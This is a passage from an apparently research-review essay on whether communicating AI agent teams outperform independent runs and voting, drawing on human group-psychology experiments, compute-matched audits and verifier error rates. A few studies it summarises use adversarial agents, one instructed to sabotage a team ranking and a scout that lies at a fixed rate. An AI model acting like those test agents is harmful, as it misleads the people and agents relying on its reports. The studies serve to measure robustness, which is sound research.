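In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, communicating agents computed parity more accurately than a vote did, especially for long strings, and their accuracy held up better when they had to find a fact in a long document. The agents followed fixed protocols that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues designed for each task, so they did not have to decide what to share. On multi-step lookups, the vote sometimes did better when a question had only four steps, the fewest tested. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that on these questions the risk of a mistake in one of the rounds outweighed the difficulty of finding the facts in a longer text. The proofs exclude this risk by assuming that agents carry out every step correctly.

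## Human groups compared with people working alone

People lose their train of thought while someone else is talking, which the searchers in these proofs never do. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared groups working together with the same number of people working alone. They call the people working alone, whose results the experimenter pools afterwards, a nominal group, which is the human equivalent of k independent runs.

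### A formula from 1955

In 1932, a psychologist named Shaw gave three puzzles to five groups of four students and to 21 students working alone. In two of the puzzles, a small boat has to carry people across a river under rules about who may stay with whom. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The groups solved 53% of their puzzles and the individuals solved 8%. Shaw attributed the groups' better results to the interaction between members.

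Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how much of this gap would appear even if group members never spoke. Their first model gives a group of k people the same chance of success as k independent runs, 1 − (1−p)^k, where p is the chance that one person solves the puzzle alone.

| Puzzle | Solved alone | Predicted for four people | Solved by groups of four |
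|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

On two of the puzzles, chance could easily explain why the groups did better than the formula predicts, though with just five groups, the test could have missed a real benefit of discussion. On the missionaries puzzle, which nobody solved alone, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

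Lorge and Solomon's second model divides a puzzle into stages, and a group succeeds if it has someone who can do each stage. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages of a puzzle, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four has a 48% chance of including someone who can do both stages, but a 61% chance of covering both stages between its members. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match the 60% that Shaw's groups achieved, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. The same idea is behind Park and colleagues' relay, in which a team finishes a task because different members complete different steps. Both 1955 models assume that a majority without the answer won't overrule a member who has it, which is reasonable for puzzles whose solutions are easy to check.

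### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) tested this with 12 groups of four men and 48 men working alone, whom they combined at random into 12 nominal groups. Everyone worked on the same three problems under Osborn's rules, which were to produce as many ideas as possible and not to criticise. Not counting repeats, the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

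Diehl and Stroebe then tested three possible causes. One was that people in a group make less effort because nobody can tell who contributed what. When participants were told that each person would be assessed separately, output rose, but nominal groups still produced 84 ideas and talking groups 32. Another was fear of being judged. Students working alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic in normal conditions and 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. But when Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same threat for some groups and some individuals, it did not significantly change the gap between them. Across all conditions in that experiment, nominal groups averaged 82 ideas and talking groups 41.

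The remaining possible cause was having to wait for a turn to speak. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another member of their set of four was talking. Some students could speak only when all the lights were off, while others could ignore the lights.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
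| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

Taking turns cut output by more than half, even when the students could not hear one another. Hearing the others' ideas made no significant difference, but each condition had only three sets of four, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Talk filled only 73% of the groups' session, so they did not simply run out of time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interrupts the thinking that would have led to the next one.

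These experiments mostly counted ideas, whereas best-of-n depends on the quality of the best one. In the experiment on effort, ideas from real and nominal groups were about equally good on average. But nominal groups had more good ideas (13 against 3 when participants expected individual assessment), as one would expect if they produced more ideas of similar quality.

### Puzzles on which groups beat the best individual

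Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) found a task on which talking does help. A hidden code matches the letters A to J with the digits 0 to 9. On each turn, the solvers write a sum in letters, learn the answer in letters, and can then check a guess about the code. A well-chosen sum saves many turns. For example, the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so adding all ten letters reveals the letters for 4 and 5 in one turn.

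The experiment involved 760 students, who worked alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three or more beat the best of the same number of individuals. The Psychologist reported that they solved the code faster and used more sophisticated equations, but that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs only matched two people working separately, according to Scientific American. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals from nominal groups on arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

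Even on logic problems, groups do not always have this advantage. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), groups of four tried to work out a hidden rule from examples. In one experiment, they were only as good at finding the correct rule as the second-best of four individuals. In another, which gave them more time, they only matched the best individual.

A code-breaker can use each answer a colleague obtains, because it rules out possibilities for everyone, but someone listing ideas has much less use for a colleague's idea, except to avoid repeating it. *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence* (2004) supports this distinction. Brainstorming was one part of its rule-finding task, and nominal groups of four still did better at the brainstorming than groups that met face to face. Groups therefore seem to do worse than people working alone at generating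 ideas, even when the wider task rewards sharing evidence.

### How fast should solutions spread?

Other researchers have studied people who do communicate, varying how quickly solutions pass between them. They often picture a problem as a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is the score. A solver who only moves uphill reaches the top of a smooth landscape with one peak, but on a rugged landscape usually ends up on a minor peak with no better solution nearby.

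Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents searching a rugged landscape. Each agent copied its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour scored higher than it did, and otherwise looked for a small improvement of its own. Networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because the agents soon converged on the same peak.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite with real people. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a landscape, and each person saw the results of their neighbours in one of eight networks. People who shared results did better on average than people who searched independently, and the networks that spread information fastest did best. Mason and Watts had expected slow networks to do better on this landscape.

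How people use the information could explain part of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations that produced both results by changing how agents learn from one another. Slow networks did better when agents copied the most successful member they could see, and fast networks did better when agents followed the most common solution.

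Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) offer another explanation in *Copy or collaborate?*, using a simulation that includes a baseline of agents searching alone. Each of 16 agents has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some distant solutions that others can't. An agent can either jump to a better neighbour's position or stay where it is and ask what its neighbours, with their skills, would try next. On a rugged landscape, the best solution found by agents that only copied was worse than the best found by agents that never communicated, while agents that only asked for suggestions found a better one. Fast networks helped the agents that asked and hurt those that copied, so Lazer and Friedman's result and Mason and Watts's can both be right.

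Copying raised the average score, even when it lowered the best. Many studies in the literature report averages, but a user who keeps only the best of k results cares only about the best score. In Akçakır and colleagues' model, a group can improve both scores by asking for suggestions at first and copying only at the end.

### Harder problems favour independence

The answer also depends on how difficult the problem is. *Learning along with others* (2013) reports that as good solutions become harder to find, groups do best in networks where people mainly see their near neighbours. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, describe 16 competitions in which data scientists tried to improve complex statistical models and adopted a peer's solution only if it was better. In every trial, the groups whose networks spread information more slowly found better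 solutions.

Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, directly compared sharing solutions with best-of-n. Eight people either searched separately, and only the best result counted, or worked one after another, each starting from the previous person's solution. A solution had ten features, and each person could change only three or six of them. The chains did better on smooth landscapes because later members could improve features that earlier members could not change. The independent searchers did better on rugged landscapes because they ended up on different peaks.

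The scoring disadvantaged the chains because only the last person's final solution counted. After trying something worse, participants failed to return immediately to their previous solution 11% of the time, so a chain could lose a good solution found by an earlier member. A verifier that kept the best solution from any point in the chain would have prevented this and might have narrowed the gap on rugged landscapes.

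### Contact with breaks

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, looked for a way to gain from sharing without losing variety. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through 25 cities, with each person submitting a route in each of 17 rounds. Some saw their partners' routes every round, some every third round and some never. In a second set of trials, participants could also reload their own best route with one click.

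| Contact with partners | Group found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Found it when people could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Constant contact made the best route in a group worse. With intermittent contact, the best routes were about as good as with no contact, and the average route was as good as with constant contact. Routes improved most when people saw one another's work after a period apart. Even the person with the best route improved then, apparently by borrowing good sections from routes that were worse overall.

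The result is less favourable to communication if only the best solution matters. Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route slightly more often than groups with no contact, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that breaks can prevent the harm from constant contact, but not that contact with breaks beats the best of three people working alone.

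Fang, Lee and Schilling (2010) reached a similar conclusion about organizations. They simulated a company divided into partly isolated subgroups. The separation kept different ideas alive, and a few links between subgroups let the best ones spread. The company learned less in the long run if it had too many links or almost none. This may not count against the teams in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which never exchange anything. The simulation measures what the whole company learns, while Wang and colleagues keep only the best team's result, so the other teams never need to catch up.

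### Which causes apply to AI agents

Brainstorming groups lose productivity mainly because members have to wait their turn. Flat teams of AI agents mostly avoid this problem because they can all write to a log or forum at the same time. Orchestrated teams can still have it, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, workers lost time waiting for their manager. But eliminating the wait doesn't by itself make a group better than its members. Stroebe and Diehl later reviewed ways to overcome the problem in human groups and found that even the most successful only raised people to the level they would have reached alone. A more recent review, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, is more positive about electronic brainstorming, the closest human equivalent of an agents' forum, in which people type their ideas into a shared system.

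People find it hard to think about something else while they are listening. An agent can read a message and then resume exactly where it stopped, but each message uses tokens and takes up space in its context.

The benefit of working apart could be smaller for agents than for Bernstein and colleagues' participants. Agents can normally save their best solution in a file and return to it, and when people could do the same, the differences between the three kinds of contact almost disappeared. Being able to reload a good route made people explore less, so those who worked apart had less variety to offer one another. Agents might behave differently if their instructions tell them to keep trying new approaches, as Park and colleagues' instructions do.

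Differences in skill are harder to reproduce. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, asking a neighbour for suggestions helps only because the neighbour has a different skill. Two agents with the same skill would see the same options from the same position, so neither would learn anything by asking. Copies of one language model are much more alike in skill than a cardiologist and a gastroenterologist, although copies that have run different experiments know different things.

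Ease of checking carries over most directly from human groups to AI agents. The code-breakers received a reliable answer after every question, much as an agent does when it can run a scorer while it works. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, people searching a virtual world benefited from watching others mainly when they followed those who were doing well, so they needed some way to tell who was succeeding.

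Whether agents share evidence or finished solutions may also matter. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), networks of 16 people collected clues and proposed theories to explain them. People in tightly connected clusters found more varied information but proposed less varied theories. A team of agents could try to gather varied information without narrowing its range of theories by sharing measurements and failed experiments from the start, and holding back complete solutions until each agent has developed its own.

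## Whether both sides get equal resources

Psychologists could match a group with people working alone by using the same number of people for the same length of time. AI agents are harder to match because two sets of five agents can work for the same number of hours while one set reads several times as much text, costs twice as much or calls a scorer more often. Part of the dispute over whether communication helps comes from studies that equalized different resources.

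Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes recording six resources for each side: thinking tokens, total tokens read and written, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools such as compilers and verifiers. Hardly any experiment can equalize all six, so experimenters have to choose in advance which to match. Experimenters credit a communicating system with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of each chosen resource. They rule out a gain if a baseline does at least as well while using no more of any chosen resource. If a baseline loses with fewer resources or wins with more, the result is undetermined.

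In Choi and colleagues' study, a vote over the opening answers scored higher on average than debate. The vote used no more resources than debate did, so the result counts against debate.

### What a debate costs in samples

Most baselines need a calculation to show how many independent samples would use as many tokens as a debate. Suppose the prompt has c tokens and each answer has ℓ, so one sample uses c + ℓ. If K agents debate for T rounds, they write KT answers, which costs KT(c + ℓ). In every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest answers of its K−1 peers, which adds (T−1)K(K−1)ℓ. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

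k_tok = KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r, with r = ℓ / (c + ℓ).

With five agents, two rounds and answers four times as long as the prompt (r = 0.8), the agents write 10 answers and read 20. The debate uses as many tokens as 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 samples, so a vote over five samples uses less than a fifth as many. A five-round debate uses as many tokens as 89 samples if the agents read only the latest answers, and 225 if they read every earlier one.

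The figure of 26 counts tokens read and tokens written equally. Reading is faster, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. Other measures give quite different figures for the same two-round debate.

| What both sides get equally | Samples that match the debate |
|---|---|
| Total tokens | 26 |
| Money, if writing a token costs five times as much as reading one | 14 |
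| Machine time, by Wunderlich and colleagues' formulas | 12 |
| Answers written | 10 |
| Elapsed time, if all samples run at once | No limit |

The last row has no limit because a two-round debate takes about as long as two answers written one after the other, while a vote of any size takes only as long as its slowest answer.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this accounting to re-examine nine published studies, which tested 516 combinations of system, model and benchmark. In 318 cases, the studies compared a communicating system both with a single run and with several independent samples. The system beat the single run in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the independent samples. Only 15 of those 53 wins over a single run were larger than chance would easily produce, so many of them were already weak evidence.

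Eight of the studies had a baseline that drew several samples or worked under the same budget limit. Communicating systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower than these baselines on average, and they trailed on average in every study. The deficit was 1.6 points in the 170 comparisons where both sides had the same limit on thinking tokens, iterations, answers or agents, and 5.6 points in the other 304, which had no such limit. One study in the second group reported the best of several baseline scores, which made its baselines look too strong. The 1.6-point figure is probably the better estimate of the harm from communication. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's estimate of the noise, more than half of all the comparisons showed differences too small to distinguish from noise.

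Under the rule for crediting gains, 356 of the 516 combinations failed to beat a baseline that used no more resources. Another 51 beat a baseline that had the same limit or used more resources, and 109 were undetermined. These proportions describe the nine studies, not the whole literature, because the studies were not chosen by a systematic search, six were themselves sceptical audits, and one supplied over a third of the combinations. The audit also includes no long runs like those by Park and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, in which teams worked for hours with a scorer.

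### The study in which mixture-of-agents leads

The ninth study is the exception. In May 2026, Wunderlich and colleagues reported that, with similar amounts of computing, mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7 points on the MMLU-Pro exam and debate beat voting by 1.3. They measured computing as machine time, estimated from the arithmetic a model performs and the time its processors take to load the model's weights. With their hardware figures, a model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one.

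Measuring machine time favors mixture-of-agents because most of the tokens it uses are input. The winning version had three layers of five calls, followed by one final call. It generated 16 answers, and its calls read earlier answers 55 times in total. If answers are four times as long as the prompt, as in the example above, it uses about as much machine time as 20 independent samples, but about as many total tokens as 60.

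Even so, the choice of measure probably does not explain the lead. Voting had stopped improving at around ten samples, so 60 samples would have scored little better than 20. A cleaner comparison comes from a smaller version in which three calls propose answers and a fourth combines them, using at most as many tokens as seven samples. It scored 70.1%, while the best vote scored 68.7% with ten samples. The smaller version therefore scored higher with fewer tokens, although the 1.4-point difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the study's two headline results as undetermined because their costs come from points on a chart and were not matched question by question.

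Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment points the other way. It tested a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from the same exam. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 14,000. That gap could easily be due to chance. But mixture-of-agents scored 50.8%, 7.2 points below voting at the same number of tokens, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. When debating agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' answers, they still scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages seems to have made little difference.

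Model size alone does not explain the conflict, because Wunderlich and colleagues also found some mixtures efficient with the 8B model. Tuning may matter more. They tried 34 configurations across the four methods and reported the best of each, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested one mixture chosen in advance. Picking the best of many designs exaggerates its advantage. In a simulation where no design was truly better than the baseline, picking the best of 20 without retesting it on new questions produced a false win about 25% of the time, compared with 2% with retesting. But testing a single untuned design may understate what the method can do. For tight budgets, up to about three times what a single run uses, Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting.

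### Searching for security flaws

Two groups of tool-using agents can differ in their assignments as well as their budgets. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the communicating agents found 266 flaws, using about 100,000 tokens per flaw, while the independent agents found 21, using about 310,000 tokens per flaw.

That gap is not a fair measure of the effect of communication, because only the communicating agents could search outside the projects' core code. They also reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new.

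The communicating agents used 27 million tokens, and about half of the flaws they found were in the core code. Dividing all 27 million tokens by the number of core flaws gives roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' figure. This overstates the communicating agents' token use per core flaw, because they used some of those tokens outside the core. The independent agents' figure is also uncertain because they found only 21 flaws, so chance could put it anywhere from about 200,000 to 500,000 tokens per flaw.

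The experiment therefore does not show that communication helps agents search a given piece of code more efficiently. The communicating agents' clearest advantage was the freedom to choose where to search, which independent agents could have had too. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom and 27 million tokens, though without a forum more of them might search the same places.

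Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. Every distinct flaw counts in this task, so a second method is useful if it finds flaws the first one misses. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and added nine new flaws. The communicating agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate. At that rate, they would have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens, perhaps half of them in the core code. On these figures, extending the team's run would have been a better use of the tokens.

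### What coding teams cost

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with orchestrated teams, measuring the resources each used in dollars and minutes. OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications. In a team, a lead agent could give parts of the work to up to five helpers at once. Other agents tested each application in a browser, and its score was the share of tests it passed. The models' effort setting controls how much they reason.

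| Model and effort | Score, single agent → team | Cost per application | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 min |

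A team cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and the only statistically significant gain was GPT 6 Sol's at medium effort. Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because each helper has its own context and the system resends all of it to the model with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, while the single agent read 55 million.

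Even the significant gain does not show that a team was the best use of the money, because GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort team cost as much as two and a half single agents and Vals AI did not test the best of two or three independent runs. A single GPT 6 Sol agent at maximum effort scored 89.0%, higher than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. A single Opus agent at medium effort was better value still, scoring 91.5%, slightly more than GPT 6 Sol's maximum-effort team, at less than half the price. Vals AI ran each set-up only once, on one kind of software, so small differences in the table mean little.

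The gain may also come more from dividing the work than from discussing it. When Samway and colleagues gave similar coding teams a tool for sending messages during the work, teams of the two stronger models scored about the same as without it, and teams of the weakest model scored 4 to 7 points lower. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's results anyway.

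### Tokens, money and elapsed time

For a fixed number of tokens, the better method depends on the task. On short questions, voting is the safer choice, and small mixtures of agents are the strongest alternative. On long tasks with a scorer, the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that communication can be worth its extra tokens. Team members in Wang and colleagues' tests used more tokens than independent agents. Correcting for this would change little at large budgets, because extra independent runs add so little there, but the imbalance could decide a comparison of only a few runs.

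A team and a set of independent runs with equal limits may still use different amounts. In most of the tests in *OpenCollab* (2026), teams of three coding agents used only 2.9 to 4.2 million of the 6 million tokens they were allowed.

Token totals are also a poor measure of cost, because providers charge far less for cached text than for new text. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) notes that two runs with similar totals can differ several-fold in price. When money is limited, it makes sense to try a stronger model or more effort before adding teammates. Results from Vals AI and from Wunderlich and colleagues support this. In the Wunderlich study, a single run of the 70B model scored 64.3%, while every arrangement of the 8B model scored below 53%, including some that used more machine time.

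Teams can also cost less if only the lead is an expensive model. Samway and colleagues paired a GPT-5.6 Sol lead with 16 cheap helpers that only gathered information and planned. This team came within 1.4 points of a team made up entirely of Sol and cost 70% less.

On long optimization tasks, a team can outperform a single agent at the same cost. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a single agent made software for an AMD chip 1.65 times as fast for $300, and a team using the same model made it 2.13 times as fast for the same amount. This is one comparison with one long solo run, and several shorter independent runs that split the $300 might have done better.

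A deadline favours running agents in parallel, but not necessarily having them communicate, since 100 independent agents take about as long as one. To finish sooner than a single agent, a team has to divide the work or pass on progress efficiently, and coding teams often fail to do so. The teams in Samway and colleagues' main comparison took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long as a single agent. In *OpenCollab*, most teams averaged 44 to 59 minutes, compared with 28 to 30 for one agent. GPT 6 Sol's teams were faster than its single agents, but by only half a minute at medium effort.

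The case for teams is stronger when a single agent cannot spend the whole budget before the deadline. In a second test in *Evolving Agent Teams*, a single agent and a team each had 20 hours and identical hardware to speed up the same program. The single agent spent $200 in that time. The team spent that much in about eight hours, and its program was by then about as good as the single agent's final version. It went on to spend $509 and finished with the faster program on every workload. The team was therefore the better choice for someone who needed the best program within 20 hours, but offered little to someone with $200 and no deadline. *ENPIRE* (2026) found a similar trade-off when agents developed control programs for real robots. Larger groups succeeded sooner, but their token use rose much faster than the time fell, with a sharp increase between four agents and eight.

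## Whether agents can tell better results from worse ones

A user who pools independent runs has to recognise a good result only once, after every run has ended. In a communicating team, agents have to judge results each time they decide whether to adopt a peer's finding. Each decision affects the work that follows, so small error rates can add up. If 2% of the findings that agents adopt are false, a result that builds on 20 of them has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one false finding. But a team can also gain more from a good verifier, because it can use the verifier at every step.

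### When a round of talk lowers accuracy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for debate also shows when talking makes a group less accurate. If a fraction p of the agents have the right answer, and in each round agents correct wrong answers with probability a and abandon right ones with probability b, the expected fraction with the right answer after the round is

p + (1 − p)a − pb.

This is lower than p whenever p is above a/(a + b).

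For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. If 80 of 100 agents start with the right answer, then on average 4 of the 20 wrong agents correct themselves and 8 of the 80 right ones change to a wrong answer, which leaves 76 right. Further rounds bring the number down towards 67. If only 50 agents start with the right answer, on average 10 correct themselves and 5 go wrong, so the number rises to 55. Talking therefore harms the group when more than two-thirds of its members are already right, even though a wrong agent is twice as likely to correct itself as a right one is to go wrong.

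A verifier changes this by blocking bad switches. If agents can switch only to answers the verifier approves, and it approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then a falls to 0.18, b falls to 0.01, and the threshold rises to 95%. If 80 agents are right at the start, a round of talk helps even with a poor verifier, as long as it approves fewer than 45% of wrong answers.

The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers are right. If agents tend to follow the majority, a group can become unanimous whether the majority is right or wrong. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro, five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent agents. Debate and voting were about equally accurate in this test, so the main harm was that debate made mistakes harder to notice and would far more often mislead a user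 who trusts unanimous answers.

### Teams that average expert and non-expert views

Some agents know more than others, and a team could do well by deferring to them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from research on human groups to test whether teams do this. In one, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a yacht fire, and one of the agents, the expert, received the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' rankings had 56% more error than the expert's. The figure was 59% when the experimenters told every agent who the expert was, so knowing whom to trust made no clear difference. In a similar exercise about a crash landing on the moon, the figures were 79% without that information and 82% with it. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

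The transcripts show agents looking for a compromise. In the moon exercise, one expert explained that a portable heater should not be ranked higher because the crew was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled temperature. A non-expert called these points valid but still suggested moving the heater up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more had larger errors in two of the three exercises, although this correlation doesn't prove that compromise caused them. The loss also grew as teams went from two agents to eight. Averaging did protect teams when one member had instructions to sabotage the ranking, and their results hardly got worse.

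These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are weak by current standards. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of mostly stronger models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single member | Team told whom to trust | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
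| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The last column shows perfect selection, which counts a question as solved if at least one member answered it correctly. Pappu and colleagues report that teams using ordinary discussion lose between 6.3% and 41.1% of what they could achieve with perfect selection. But teams came within two points of their best single member on four benchmarks and fell well short only on MATH-500. Discussion also beat the vote on all five benchmarks, probably because a vote counts weak members as much as strong ones.

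Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams' main problem is using expertise rather than identifying it. This fits the survival exercises better than the benchmarks, where telling the team which member was best for each question cut the loss on Humanity's Last Exam from 41% to 24% and left a loss of only 4% to 7% on the other four. A user could not normally provide this information, because the experimenters worked out who was best by checking the members' answers.

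A team can produce a right answer and still choose a wrong one. In Zou's later experiments, teams that had learned how to organise a discussion each produced up to ten candidate solutions, and one member picked the answer. On three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, the candidates included a right answer for 87.9% of questions, but the member picked a right answer for only 72.8%. The drop was smaller, from 75.2% to 66.7%, on the maths and physics benchmarks, where the teams did better than perfect selection among their members' independent answers. Right reasoning is probably easier to recognise in maths, where a reader can check each step.

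### Facts that only one agent holds

A lone dissenter may be wrong, or may know something the others don't. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favor the wrong choice and the facts that reveal the right one are split among the members. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had it. The groups failed either because agents did not mention what only they knew or because the others did not give it enough weight.

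Independent runs would not solve this problem, because no agent sees enough to find the right answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B with four options and five agents. A vote over 30 answers from agents that each saw part of the evidence was right 1.0% of the time. Debate with about the same number of tokens was right 18.2% of the time, still below the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%.

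The debaters shared all their private facts on only 6% of questions. They also reinforced one another's mistakes. When an agent and its four peers all favoured the wrong option, the agent changed its mind 4% of the time after reading the peers' messages, compared with 63% after reading messages about unrelated questions.

If all the evidence fits in one agent's context, the simplest remedy is to give all of it to one agent. On long tasks, agents produce new evidence as they work. A log of every measurement, like the one Park and colleagues' teams keep, would make teams rely less on agents choosing to report what they find.

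Making agents trust one another more would fix this problem but create another. In another Anthropic test, an agent made decisions such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could identify it only by noticing that its reports contradicted the others. Mythos 5 was right about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while accuracy for Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents that gave more weight to claims made by only one agent would do better on hidden-profile tasks, but the lying scout would fool them more easily. They need a way to check the particular claim, which a verifier can provide.

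### How imperfect verifiers limit independent runs

Few verifiers are perfect. Test suites miss bugs, the checks available on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were incomplete, and language models acting as judges sometimes find wrong arguments convincing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for how much this limits best-of-n. Suppose each run is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Any one answer then passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the answers that pass, the choice is right with probability

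(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The term in the second bracket is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. The fraction tp/s is the share of passing answers that are correct, and extra runs do not change it.

Suppose a run is right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If one accepted answer is picked at random, the choice is right 55% of the time with ten runs and 69% with 100. More runs don't raise that 69%, even though 100 runs almost certainly include a right answer. If a run is right only 1% of the time, the limit falls to 17%, because the verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every right one. A verifier that works well on easy tasks can therefore leave mostly wrong choices on hard ones.

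Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using the same 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. They used the problems' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which passing programs were correct. Weaker models passed the original tests with wrong programs more often than stronger models did. Some did so often enough that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

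The share of wrong programs among those that passed also grew with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems early and left only the hard ones for later attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for the four Llama models they plotted. The exact number depends on these older models and on tests that cover little, but the number of useful attempts is limited with any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

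A verifier with even a modest error rate can pick far fewer right answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each of 512 school maths questions 32 times. A perfect verifier picked a right answer for 77.2% of the questions. When the experimenters reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, the figure fell to 53.1%, and with 30% reversed it was 28.7%. With half reversed, the verifier did no better than picking an answer at random.

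Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right, if it lets through more wrong answers without a similar increase in right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

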